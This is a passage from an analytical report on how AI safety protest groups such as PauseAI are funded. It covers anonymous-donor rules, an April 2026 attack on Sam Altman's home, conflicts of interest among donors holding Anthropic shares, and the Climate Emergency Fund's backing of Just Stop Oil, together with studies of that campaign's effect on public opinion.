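PauseAI's refusal to break the law also predates the grant. The founders of StopAI, which began in 2024, had been involved in PauseAI but wanted to use civil disobedience. Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that she "kicked them out". The institute made its large grant to PauseAI in 2025, so that money cannot explain the split. PauseAI has kept marching since then, and Fournes calls the London march the largest AI safety protest so far.

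Miller also says PauseAI UK's tone is measured because many of its members had never campaigned before. He admits that groups often have short-term incentives to soften their message, but thinks PauseAI's name protects it by committing it to a pause. One person who joined the London march complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction. PauseAI had organised the march with Pull the Plug, which campaigns against AI's present harms, so the speaker more likely left extinction out to keep an ally than because of pressure from a donor whose own demands are similar.

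Money most clearly affected how much the campaigners could do. PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and about 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. Miller noticed that more people came to protests when more work went into organising them, and that one in February 2025 was small because he had been busy. He guessed that the group had a 20 per cent chance of recruiting 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transformed the world, and a 50 per cent chance with ten staff. The second figure is very optimistic for a group that would need to grow a hundredfold. His observation about turnout is better evidence that paying organisers would help.

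### Taking money from people who won't be named

In 2026 PauseAI UK adopted rules for gifts from donors who want to stay publicly anonymous. Its director would have preferred to publish every donation, but much of the money on offer was conditional on anonymity, and the group urgently needed to hire.

Some of these donors may work for AI companies and fear retaliation from their employers. Others may support political candidates and worry that the companies' political committees will attack those candidates in response. Donors may also want to support think tanks or private lobbyists who do not want to be associated with a grassroots campaign.

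If this last motive leads people who openly fund inside work to fund protest in secret, public records exaggerate how sharply donors divide between the two. Some donors would also be avoiding public association with protest to protect their other grantees, not because they think protest is ineffective. PauseAI UK did not say how many of its donors had this motive, so the size of the effect is unknown.

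Anonymous donations make it easy to criticize a group that claims to speak for ordinary citizens. The donor might be an AI company paying for protests against a competitor, an investor who has bet that AI shares will fall, or a foreign government that wants to slow down British AI. PauseAI UK could not rule out these possibilities by refusing to learn who its donors were, because outsiders could not check that it really didn't know.

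The group decided to identify its donors itself. Anyone who gives more than £1,000 must supply a name, an email address and a country of residence, and the group checks whether the person is under sanctions or notorious. Donors who give more than £10,000 must also explain where the money came from, whether they are acting for someone else and whether they have a large financial interest in AI, not counting diversified funds. The board then decides whether to accept the gift, and it will return any that comes with an attempt to influence strategy. The same rules apply to advisers who recommend gifts, because a few of them can nearly always find someone to fund a project they like.

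At the time, the board consisted of the director and three other long-standing PauseAI members who had never been paid for their work for the group. This arrangement gives the group reasonable protection against a donor who makes demands. It does much less to stop the group from avoiding things donors might dislike, because the people who set the strategy know who the donors are and can guess what would upset them. The director's own salary may also depend on a gift that he and the rest of the board are considering.

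PauseAI wants people to see a pause as common sense, which is harder if its own donors will not say publicly that they support one. To keep its donors secret, the group must also refuse to say who has turned it down, because outsiders could otherwise work out the donors by elimination. That makes it harder to get advice on fundraising, and researchers cannot see the rejected applications they would need to judge donors' preferences.

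### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman. Police accused a 20-year-old man of the attack. He allegedly also went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Reporters soon found that he had been active on PauseAI's server on Discord, an online chat service.

PauseAI said he had joined the server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none containing an explicit call to violence. One, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Elmore pointed out that the server was public and separate from her own group's channels, and that he had never held an official role.

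He had also joined StopAI's public forum, where he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. StopAI said it firmly told him yes, and that he then stopped posting.

Goldman named the Future of Life Institute as PauseAI's largest funder in an article about the firebombing, published five days after the attack. Cautious donors had worried about this kind of publicity, which the institute received even though PauseAI is a lawful group that forbids violence.

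It is much less clear that funding PauseAI made the attack more likely. The attacker posted 34 messages in two years, fewer than two a month, on a server with more than 2,000 members. Someone already worried about AI would naturally look for others who shared the worry, so his presence there is not evidence that the group radicalised him.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic who has totalled the field's funding, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. This is plausible, but PauseAI is only one source of such talk. Researchers, bestselling authors and the heads of AI companies, including Altman, have also warned that AI might cause human extinction. If these warnings radicalise people, a donor could not prevent that by refusing to fund marches, and would also have to worry about many of the researchers it already supports.

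Others think peaceful campaigns reduce the risk of violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of StopAI's leaders, argued that nonviolent organising gives frightened people an alternative to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned that ignoring people's concerns can lead to resentment and, among a few, violence. Neither had data on AI campaigners, and one attack is not enough to show whether groups like PauseAI attract violent people, calm them, or both.

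StopAI's history gives donors a better reason for caution. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that one of StopAI's co-founders was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. He had also allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and was still missing in April 2026, according to Goldman. StopAI says it removed him in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

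A small group can quickly lose control of its members, and donors can't easily tell from outside which groups will. PauseAI also takes this danger seriously. Fournes's appeal lists association with violence among the ways the movement could fail, and says the damage could be catastrophic if the group doesn't respond fast. PauseAI's remedies are to disown anyone who advocates violence and to keep the power to withdraw its name from national groups.

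These precautions require somebody to read a public server with thousands of members, notice worrying messages and decide what to do about them, which is hard for a group that relies on volunteers. A donor worried about violence could therefore pay for moderators and training, or make them a condition of a grant. But good moderation would not have kept the Future of Life Institute out of the news, so a donor worried mainly about its reputation would still have reason not to fund the group.

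The institute was still willing to support PauseAI US publicly after the attack. It published its $200,000 grant to the group on 12 May 2026, about a month later, though it may have chosen the grant earlier.

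## Donors who hold shares in AI companies

Most of the money for the Future of Life Institute's campaigns comes from a cryptocurrency fortune. Several of the field's other large donors have invested in the AI companies that campaigners want to restrain, and critics suspect this is why those donors avoid funding campaigns for a pause. The investments are fairly well documented, but their effect on grants is much harder to establish.

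### Early investors in Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, which raised $124 million that year. Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Macroscopic Ventures, then under a different name, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round. *Macroscopic Ventures*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopaedia, lists that round among Macroscopic's investments too.

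The main AI safety funders gave $554 million in 2025, and $475 million of that (86 per cent) came from grantmakers that Tallinn, Moskovitz, Schmidt and Macroscopic fund or run. Some of these investors may have sold their shares by then, and only Moskovitz's stake has a published estimate.

Forbes India valued Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic at $500 million in mid-November 2025. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved it into a non-profit vehicle early that year. Tuna said they wanted any large return to go back into philanthropy, and wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The couple have not disclosed which non-profit holds the shares, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Neither they nor their foundation own shares in OpenAI, although Open Philanthropy gave it a $30 million grant.

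The stake has probably gained a great deal of value since then. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $350 billion in November. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* dates the company's Nasdaq listing to 19 November 2026. The listing valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. If Forbes based its estimate on the $350 billion valuation, the same shares would be worth about $2.1 billion at the listing. If it used the $183 billion valuation, they would be worth $4.1 billion. Both figures assume that the non-profit sold no shares, and they ignore dilution from the new shares that Anthropic issued in the meantime.

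### The founders, the staff and the company's own fund

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, a portion worth $112 billion at the listing price. This implies they owned about $140 billion of shares, or 9 per cent of the company. They would keep $28 billion, an average of $4 billion each.

Even a small part of the pledge could greatly increase AI safety funding. If the founders gave away 5 per cent of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get $560 million a year, about as much as its main funders gave in 2025. But the founders' interests go well beyond AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote about his donations on GiveWell's blog in 2010, and at least one founder planned to support a government savings scheme for children.

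Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports an estimate by the technology news site TechCrunch that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that the company would add about $53 billion. Anthropic gives three shares for each share donated by longer-serving employees and one for each share donated by newer staff. About half of its employees take part.

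Companies usually match gifts only to registered charities. If Anthropic does the same, a longer-serving employee who gives $1 million in shares to a charity would deliver $4 million including the match, at a cost after tax of about $650,000. The same gift to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group would deliver only the $1 million it cost the donor. Each dollar of the donor's own money would provide about $6 to a charity but only $1 to a lobbying group. This would put lobbying groups at a large disadvantage, but not PauseAI US, which is a charity.

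In October 2026 Anthropic announced a further commitment, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would hold 5 per cent of the company's shares. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, describes the fund as a company wholly owned by Anthropic that could give to non-profits or pay groups of people directly. Anthropic says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving in any country. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* adds that the board may contribute another 2 per cent of the company's shares each time Anthropic's value rises by half, but does not have to. When Anthropic announced the fund, it had not explained in detail who would run it or how it would choose recipients.

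According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the founders will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on key matters at the company that owns the fund, including the election of some directors. The votes come from a single special share held by a company they control.

The founders' pledges, the staff gifts with their matching shares and the fund total roughly $260 billion, or about 18 per cent of the company. This is close to the roughly 20 per cent of its shares that Anthropic claims to have dedicated to the public good, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

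OpenAI has an even closer link between a charity and a company. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of OpenAI and can appoint its board. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, which is probably too low because it implies a value of only $500 billion for the whole company, its price in a share sale a year earlier.

| Holder | Holding | Estimated value ($ billion) | Cost of a 1% fall ($ million) |
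|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna's non-profit vehicle | Anthropic shares bought in 2021 | 0.5 (November 2025) | 5 |
| Anthropic's founders | About 9% of Anthropic | 140 | 1,400 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic | 75 | 750 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of OpenAI | 130 | 1,300 |

### What a campaign could cost a shareholder

If a campaign had cut Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, the holder of a $500 million stake would have lost $5 million. That is about 17 times PauseAI US's 2024 revenue, so a donor who cared only about money would not want to help such a campaign succeed.

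Most campaigns have little chance of moving a company's share price, and a donor weighing the risk to their own shares would discount the possible loss accordingly. Suppose a $1 million grant adds one chance in a thousand of a law that would cut Anthropic's value by a fifth. The expected loss on a $500 million stake is 0.001 × 0.2 × $500 million, or $100,000, a tenth of the grant. The expected loss on a $4 billion stake is $800,000, nearly as much as the grant. The probabilities are invented, but with any others the expected loss would still grow with the stake.

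In late 2025, a loss of $5 million would have been about 0.02 per cent of the roughly $21 billion that Moskovitz and Good Ventures held. A loss that small is very unlikely to have decided a grant by itself. At the listing price, the stake could be worth a tenth or more of everything the couple own or have set aside for charity, so its possible influence is a more serious concern for future grants than for past ones.

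Moskovitz and Tuna cannot get rich from the shares they moved into a non-profit, but the non-profit's future grants still depend on Anthropic's value. If it holds $4 billion of shares, a 1 per cent fall means $40 million less for malaria prevention, AI research or anything else it supports. For this reason, even a donor with no selfish motive could hesitate to fund a pause campaign.

How much a financial stake should matter to a donor depends on what the donor believes about AI. Someone who sees a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and thinks a campaign would noticeably reduce it, should consider a $40 million loss trivial. Someone who doubts that the campaign would help at all has much less reason to accept the loss. The stake is therefore most likely to influence donors who are already unsure, and Open Philanthropy's staff had described themselves as unsure about advocacy for years.

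A non-profit can end the financial tie by selling the shares and buying a broad mix of investments. Selling is easier once the company is publicly listed. Since the couple have not named the non-profit, outsiders can't check whether it has sold the shares or who makes its decisions.

A donor who owns Anthropic shares has a financial reason to oppose some campaigns but not others. A halt to the development of more powerful AI would badly damage the company's value. Controls on chip exports might raise its value by holding back foreign competitors, and a rule requiring companies to publish safety information would cost Anthropic little if the company already publishes most of that information. A donor who wanted to protect the shares would refuse to fund a campaign for a halt but might fund one for export controls.

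### Elmore's charge and Karnofsky's reply

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". She says that in 2023, when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, its staff gave her reasons that made no sense, and that she later understood the real one. Her evidence is mainly the weakness of those reasons, and she has not pointed to a document or a witness.

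The strongest fact on her side is that Holden Karnofsky, who built Open Philanthropy's AI programme, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. He stayed at Open Philanthropy for about three years after Amodei helped start Anthropic, where he now works too. If the founders' stakes are equal, hers was worth about $20 billion at the listing. She would keep $4 billion after fulfilling her pledge, so a 1 per cent fall in the share price would cost the family $40 million and the causes it supports $160 million.

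Karnofsky has acknowledged that his conflict is significant and is not going away. When he left Open Philanthropy in 2024, he explained that people were confused about his role in its grants, which was a particular problem because he was married to the company's president. A reader suggested that he might be among the people with the most to lose from a pause in AI development, and asked whether he would reduce his exposure. He answered that the shares were his wife's, that they carried important voting rights, and that selling them would not make him impartial, since he would still be married to her. He also argued that nearly everything he advocated would lower the value of the shares, if it affected them at all, and noted that he had said publicly that he would pause AI development if it were up to him.

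This is a reasonable answer to the charge that he promotes whatever makes Anthropic richer, but a less convincing one to Elmore, who complains about what the funder left out. The responsible scaling policies he supported probably cost an AI company something, but far less than a compulsory pause would. They could even protect the company's value if they led governments to think stricter rules were unnecessary. A test for bias would have to compare the measures he promoted with the stronger ones he passed over, not with doing nothing.

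More recently, Karnofsky has argued for approaches that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. A person would favour such approaches whether they wanted to protect Anthropic's value or believed that companies would accept no others.

Cari Tuna's opinions raise the same difficulty. She told Forbes India that nuclear power had been "essentially regulated out of existence" in the United States because of early accidents, and that more thoughtful rules could have prevented both the accidents and the backlash. She therefore wants AI regulated early but worries about a backlash from a frightened public. Someone with this view would favor policy research over campaigns that stress extinction, even if she had never owned shares in an AI company.

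### Anthropic's money and Public First Action

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, shows that people and companies with a stake in AI will pay for outside work. Republican and Democratic strategists founded and lead it. Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift in February, arguing that vast sums had gone to political groups that opposed safeguards and very little to groups that supported them. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. The $40 million total is more than 65 times PauseAI's budget since 2023.

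Anthropic gave to Public First Action on the condition that the money be spent on public education and policy, not on influencing the election of any candidate. Yet by April 2026 Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to three super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on election advertising. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, this money must have come from other donors, because Anthropic's could not be used in elections. Super PACs have to name their donors, but Public First Action does not, and it declined to do so.

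Anthropic's ban on spending its $40 million gift on elections doesn't stop the gift from helping the election effort. A group that can pay for its public education with the gift can save other donors' money for elections. The ban does keep the company's name out of campaign finance records.

The super PACs had to name the people who gave to them directly, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Peter Lofgren, another researcher there. The largest individual donor on record was Michael Cohen, who studies AI policy at Berkeley and gave $500,000. He told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending.

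Anthropic denies that it chose the group's policies for its own benefit, and points out that they would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. This defense is partly convincing. In July, Anthropic said that governments should be able to fine AI companies and to slow or block the release of dangerous models, which could cost it a great deal. But it also called for tighter export controls and for action against distillation attacks, in which a competitor trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Both measures would help Anthropic compete with Chinese companies. PauseAI wants to stop Anthropic from developing more powerful models, and nothing on Anthropic's list would do that.

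Public First Action was new when the first gift arrived and worked from the start for policies Anthropic already supported, so Anthropic did not need to moderate a campaign group's demands to get this result. Like Open Philanthropy with CSET, Anthropic exerted influence by deciding what kind of organisation would be large. If most of the money for public campaigning comes from company-linked donors, the public may hear far more about transparency and export controls than about a pause, even though no donor has silenced anyone.

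The Public Benefit Fund's rule against lobbying and political giving may have a similar effect on a much larger sum. It would rule out another gift like the ones to Public First Action. Read literally, it would let the fund pay for a public information campaign or a lawful march, since neither is necessarily lobbying. But the examples Anthropic gives are large donations to traditional non-profits and help for people whose jobs AI affects, so campaigners have little reason to expect much from the fund.

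### Shareholders who pay for limits and for scrutiny

Tallinn is the clearest example of a shareholder funding campaigns against his own interests. He led Anthropic's first funding round, yet his money helped to start Elmore's work on a pause and the Center for AI Policy, whose bill would have let officials block Anthropic's models. A donor protecting his shares would hardly have paid for either, though Tallinn's fund later turned down PauseAI US.

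Tallinn has funded campaigners while holding shares in AI companies, so owning shares doesn't determine what a donor funds. The shares may still have affected his giving, because he might have given campaigners even more if he hadn't owned them. Investors can also find it socially awkward to criticise a company they have backed, whatever happens to its share price.

Shareholders' money also pays for scrutiny of AI companies. Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in. This is good evidence that the funder will support work that embarrasses an AI company. But Moskovitz and Tuna own no OpenAI shares, and bad news about OpenAI might help Anthropic. Support for an equally thorough investigation of Anthropic would be much better evidence of independence.

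Transformer comes closer to providing that evidence. It published Elmore's accusation against Coefficient Giving, its main funder, and criticised Public First Action for hiding its donors. It also discloses its own funders. If a funder had wanted to use Transformer to protect Anthropic, it would probably not have run these stories.

Outside scrutiny of AI companies may come to depend more on donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic. The company's safety policy, revised in February 2026, recommends that large AI developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profit that might do these reviews, such as METR. A reviewer that owned no shares could still know that a damaging report would upset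 its donors and reduce how much they could give.

Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on those companies' share prices. Many new donors could make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving's judgement, and Berger says he does not expect Coefficient Giving to be overwhelmingly dominant. But if most of the new donors hold shares in the same two companies, a fall in those share prices would shrink most of their fortunes at the same time.

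### Looking for an effect on grants

Several of the field's donors and advisers clearly had a conflict of interest, meaning a reason to make biased decisions. Showing that the conflict changed a grant requires further evidence, such as a message that mentions the shares or a pattern of refusals that the donor's other beliefs can't explain. No such message has become public, and the available patterns mostly suggest that the shares didn't influence grants.

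Open Philanthropy's caution about public campaigning predates Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic. Karnofsky published his worries about alarming the public in 2016, five years before Moskovitz could have bought shares in the company. Open Philanthropy began to support advocacy groups after 2023, while the value of the stake was rising fast. If it had been making decisions to protect the shares, it should have become more cautious as their value rose. However, the new grants went to professional advocates with moderate demands, which fits the narrower suspicion that Open Philanthropy will fund only advocacy that Anthropic can tolerate.

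The transfer of the shares in early 2025 offers a rough test of whether the prospect of private profit was holding Moskovitz back. If it was, his grantmaking organization should have become more open to campaigns for strict limits after the transfer. But it turned down the Center for AI Policy that spring, and its published grants still include nothing for PauseAI. This suggests that private profit was not the main obstacle. Concern for the non-profit's future income may still have been an obstacle, because the transfer left that income in place.

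Organisations with little to gain from Anthropic's success made some of the same choices. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Transformer lists with PauseAI among the groups that Anthropic's staff are unlikely to support, also refused to fund the Center for AI Policy. A conflict of interest is therefore not needed to explain why other funders rejected the Center.

Comparing donors who own AI shares with those who don't reveals little about how the shares affect their grants. The Future of Life Institute, which has cryptocurrency money, funds PauseAI, while the funder backed by Moskovitz does not. But people who invested in Anthropic in 2021 often did so because they thought a careful company could make AI safer, and someone who believes that is likely to doubt that a pause is necessary or possible. The belief could therefore explain both the investment and the grants, and there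 are too few large donors to separate its effect from that of the shares statistically.

Coefficient Giving could publish its rules on when staff and board members must withdraw from a decision, and how often they have done so. It could also ask outsiders to rate a sample of anonymized applications, including some for campaigns that would hurt Anthropic and some for campaigns aimed only at Anthropic's rivals. If Coefficient Giving rejected more of the applications that threatened Anthropic than the outsiders did, Elmore's charge would become much more credible.

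Anthropic's employees may provide a better test, because there are about 5,300 of them. A commenter quoted by Transformer predicts that donors from the AI industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them", and Transformer thinks PauseAI will probably receive little of their money. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of it will go to effective altruist groups and AI safety research. These are predictions, since many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

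Researchers could compare the donations of employees who sold nearly all their shares with those of colleagues who kept them. If the sellers gave more to campaigns for a pause, owning shares might discourage such donations. But employees who sell may already have less faith in the company, so researchers would also need to compare what the two groups gave before the sales.

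## The Climate Emergency Fund and disruptive protest

The donors behind PauseAI pay for lawful marches and leaflets. Since 2022, the Climate Emergency Fund, an American charity, has instead supported only groups that use disruption, such as blocking roads or interrupting sports events, and organisations that directly help such groups. It has shown how donors can legally support activists who may go to prison. It also helped to start Just Stop Oil, a British campaign. Researchers measured the campaign's effect on public opinion while it was happening.

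### The founders and their money

After California's Woolsey Fire in 2018, the film-maker Rory Kennedy and the investor Trevor Neilson discussed how to raise awareness of climate change. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Climate Activist Ecosystem*, they concluded that major policy changes had depended on people protesting in the streets. They took the idea to Aileen Getty, an heiress to the Getty oil fortune, and founded the Climate Emergency Fund with her and Sarah Ezzy of Getty's foundation.

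Supporters had pledged $600,000 by the time the fund launched in July 2019, including $500,000 from Getty, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Aileen Getty and Rory Kennedy Lead New Climate Fund to Support Activists* (2019). Grandoni (2019), in *The Energy 202*, reported that the fund would give activists everything from cash to bullhorns. Inside Philanthropy's *Some Climate Donors, Fed Up with “Gradualism,” Are Getting Behind Protest Movements* names Extinction Rebellion, a British group known for mass civil disobedience, among the first recipients.

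The fund has no endowment, so it has to raise everything it gives away. It now has about 5,800 donors, including the musician Louise Harris, who gave it the proceeds of a song about the climate. The film director Adam McKay and the BBC presenter Chris Packham sit on its board. Climate Emergency Fund's *Case Statement* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Raised ($ million) | Granted ($ million) |
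|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| 2023 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| 2024 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 2025 | 4.7 | 4.1 |

The Climate Emergency Fund has given $22.5 million to 156 organisations since 2019. Its grants in 2023 were only 0.02 to 0.04 per cent of the $9–15 billion that climate donors gave that year. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 grant to PauseAI, about $480,000, equalled 0.09 per cent of what the main AI safety funders gave. Neither percentage includes every donor to protest groups, but the two suggest that AI safety donors are not unusually reluctant to fund protest.

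### Whether the money created the disruption

The Climate Emergency Fund gave more than $1 million in starting money to Just Stop Oil, which demanded an end to new British oil and gas projects. That was about a sixth of the $6.3 million that the fund estimates the group spent from its launch in April 2022 to July 2024. The fund also supplied most of the starting money for the A22 Network, an international coalition of similar campaigns that includes Just Stop Oil and Last Generation (Letzte Generation in Germany). It has also given grants to branches of Extinction Rebellion in the Netherlands and the United States.

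Extinction Rebellion began in 2018, before the Climate Emergency Fund existed, and the A22 Network copied an earlier British campaign, Insulate Britain. In these cases donors paid for tactics that activists had already chosen. But the fund's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that its money sometimes arrives before a group exists. The fund can then influence what kind of organisation forms, as Open Philanthropy could with CSET.

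By supporting only disruptive groups, the fund could also push others towards disruption, the reverse of the channelling that critics of foundations usually describe. Its reports don't name a group that changed its tactics for this reason. The pressure could still be strong, because the fund often covers 50 to 95 per cent of a grantee's annual costs, and applicants often say it is their only possible source of support. Disruptive climate groups can therefore depend on one donor as heavily as AI safety groups do, even though climate philanthropy is much larger and more varied.

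### Paying for the lawful part of a campaign

The Climate Emergency Fund is a 501(c)(3), so gifts to it are tax-deductible. Its grant agreements allow spending only on legal activities suitable for a charity, such as recruitment, training, public education and publicity. Most of the money pays organisers' wages, which often cover little more than their living expenses. The fund's *Apply for a Grant* says grants typically range from $25,000 to $85,000, and a grant to a new group usually lets two or three activists work full-time.

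The fund can therefore pay someone to recruit and train volunteers, but it can't pay for an illegal road blockade. The distinction matters because the IRS ruled in 1975 against a group that encouraged lawbreaking. But paying wages helps the whole campaign, including the parts the grant excludes. A hostile tax authority might question the arrangement, particularly since the fund chooses groups for their disruptive tactics and judges them partly by the publicity they get.

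The Climate Emergency Fund tells donors that they are "fully insulated from legal risk" and lets them give anonymously. The fund's *Our Donor Bill of Rights* promises reasonable steps, within the limits of the law, to protect them from political retribution. Activists do not have the same protection, and those whose wages the fund has paid must face any trial and sentence themselves if they are arrested.

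Donors could share more of this burden. *My Grandfather Showed Me Why Protest Is Essential*, an opinion article in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, argues that the law allows foundations to pay for legal defence and bail funds. The Climate Emergency Fund planned to provide legal support when it launched, but its current description of what it funds does not mention defence costs.

### What the fund counts as success

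The fund compared its grantees before and after it began to require disruption. The median disruptive grantee produced 135 news stories, compared with 8 for the median non-disruptive one. The averages were much higher, at 905 and 66, so a few spectacular protests must account for much of the coverage. For each $1,000 granted, the median was 3.04 stories for disruptive grantees and 0.11 for non-disruptive ones.

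Pandemic restrictions on gatherings during the earlier period probably made the difference look larger. But another of the fund's examples supports the same conclusion. In April 2023 a single Just Stop Oil protester interrupted the World Snooker Championship. According to the fund's reading of Google data, the interruption attracted as much interest as a peaceful march of 100,000 people that month.

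The fund's boldest claim is that each dollar Just Stop Oil spent prevented 27.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. The Labour Party won power in July 2024 and kept its promise to issue no new North Sea exploration licences. The fund assumes that this will leave 4 billion barrels of oil unburned, which at 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide per barrel would prevent 1.72 billion tonnes of emissions. It credits Just Stop Oil with 10 per cent of that, or 172 million tonnes, and divides by the $6.3 million the group spent.

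The fund's calculation includes no evidence for giving Just Stop Oil 10 per cent of the credit for Labour's policy. It also assumes that no other country will produce oil to replace what Britain leaves in the ground. But Just Stop Oil would need far less credit to match the Clean Air Task Force, the highly rated climate charity the fund compares it with. By one estimate, that charity prevented at most 1 tonne of emissions per dollar. On the fund's other assumptions, Just Stop Oil would match that with about 0.4 per cent of the credit, so whether it deserves any credit matters more than the exact share.

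### The survey around the motorway protests

From 7 to 11 November 2022, Just Stop Oil activists climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic. Social Change Lab, a British research group, knew the dates in advance and arranged for the polling company YouGov to survey a nationally representative sample before and after the protests. On 4 November, 1,741 people responded, and 1,415 of them responded again between 14 and 21 November.

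Social Change Lab looked for a radical flank effect, in which a radical group changes how people see moderate groups with similar aims. Herbert Haines coined the term in his study of donations to civil rights groups. Social Change Lab studied public opinion instead, asking people how much they had heard about Just Stop Oil, how far they identified with and supported the more moderate Friends of the Earth, and what they thought of several climate policies. *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions* shows that the policy questions used seven-point scales and included an end to new oil and gas licences.

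| Measure | Average before | Average after | Change linked to one extra point of awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of Just Stop Oil | 2.71 | 2.92 | |
| Identification with Friends of the Earth | 3.98 | 4.06 | +0.14 (p = 0.004) |
| Support for Friends of the Earth | 4.35 | 4.41 | +0.09 (p = 0.007) |
| Support for climate policies | 4.28 | 4.49 | −0.05 (p = 0.19) |

The last column shows the main result. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more also tended to become more favourable towards Friends of the Earth. Chance alone would rarely produce associations this strong. The link with support for climate policies was slightly negative, but chance could easily explain it.

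The effects were very small. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points. If the link is causal, this would have raised identification with Friends of the Earth by 0.03 points (0.21 × 0.14) and support by 0.02, about a third of the overall rise in each. The share of people who said they supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, but by this estimate most of that rise had other causes.

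The most obvious alternative explanation is COP27, the United Nations climate conference, which began the day before the protests. The researchers think it explains the rise in support for climate policies, but argue that it cannot easily explain the main result. If people had simply noticed more climate news, they argue, those people should also have become more supportive of climate policies, but greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not linked to such an increase. The argument is good but not conclusive, because the survey had no comparison group that missed the protests.

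The awareness measure is also unreliable. After the protests, 92 per cent of people said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, but about 60 per cent said the same of a made-up organisation. Asking about a radical group and a moderate one together may also have made the moderate one look better. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more willing to sign a petition, donate or attend an event for Friends of the Earth.

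The Climate Emergency Fund lists Social Change Lab among its grantees, so the researchers had some interest in a favourable result. But they registered their analysis in advance, published their data and reported the findings that did not help Just Stop Oil, including a possible polarising effect. People who identified weakly with Friends of the Earth seemed to become less supportive of climate policies as they heard more about Just Stop Oil, while those who identified strongly became more supportive. This pattern was clear when the researchers compared different people, but not when they tracked changes in the same people.

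### Three years of Just Stop Oil

A later study, *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026), followed the whole campaign and found no discernible effect on opinion about climate change or oil licences. It combined newspaper coverage from March 2022 to March 2025 with national polls and its own surveys. Concern about climate change stayed high throughout, but only 16 per cent of the public viewed Just Stop Oil favourably.

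Few people understood what Just Stop Oil wanted. In a July 2023 survey of 250 people, 83 per cent had heard of the group, but only 17 (7 per cent) could describe its demand reasonably well. The sample was not nationally representative. One possible reason for the gap is that newspaper coverage shifted from the demand to the group itself. The Guardian, a left-leaning paper, stated the demand clearly in 19 of the 27 articles that mentioned the group in April 2022, but in only 2 of 34 in June 2023.

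The campaign may still have drawn attention to its issue. Articles about oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. But the two main parties had also begun to argue over licences, which would have brought coverage anyway. Opinion moved against a ban on new licences during those months, mostly among Conservative voters, but had moved back by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments about energy security caused the temporary shift, since most people did not know that Just Stop Oil wanted a ban.

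Two of the three researchers had belonged to other civil disobedience groups, though not to Just Stop Oil. Their study can rule out a large backlash or a large gain, but national polls taken months apart would miss effects as small as those in the motorway survey. The two studies are therefore compatible, and Just Stop Oil may have made a moderate group slightly more popular without changing the public's views on oil.

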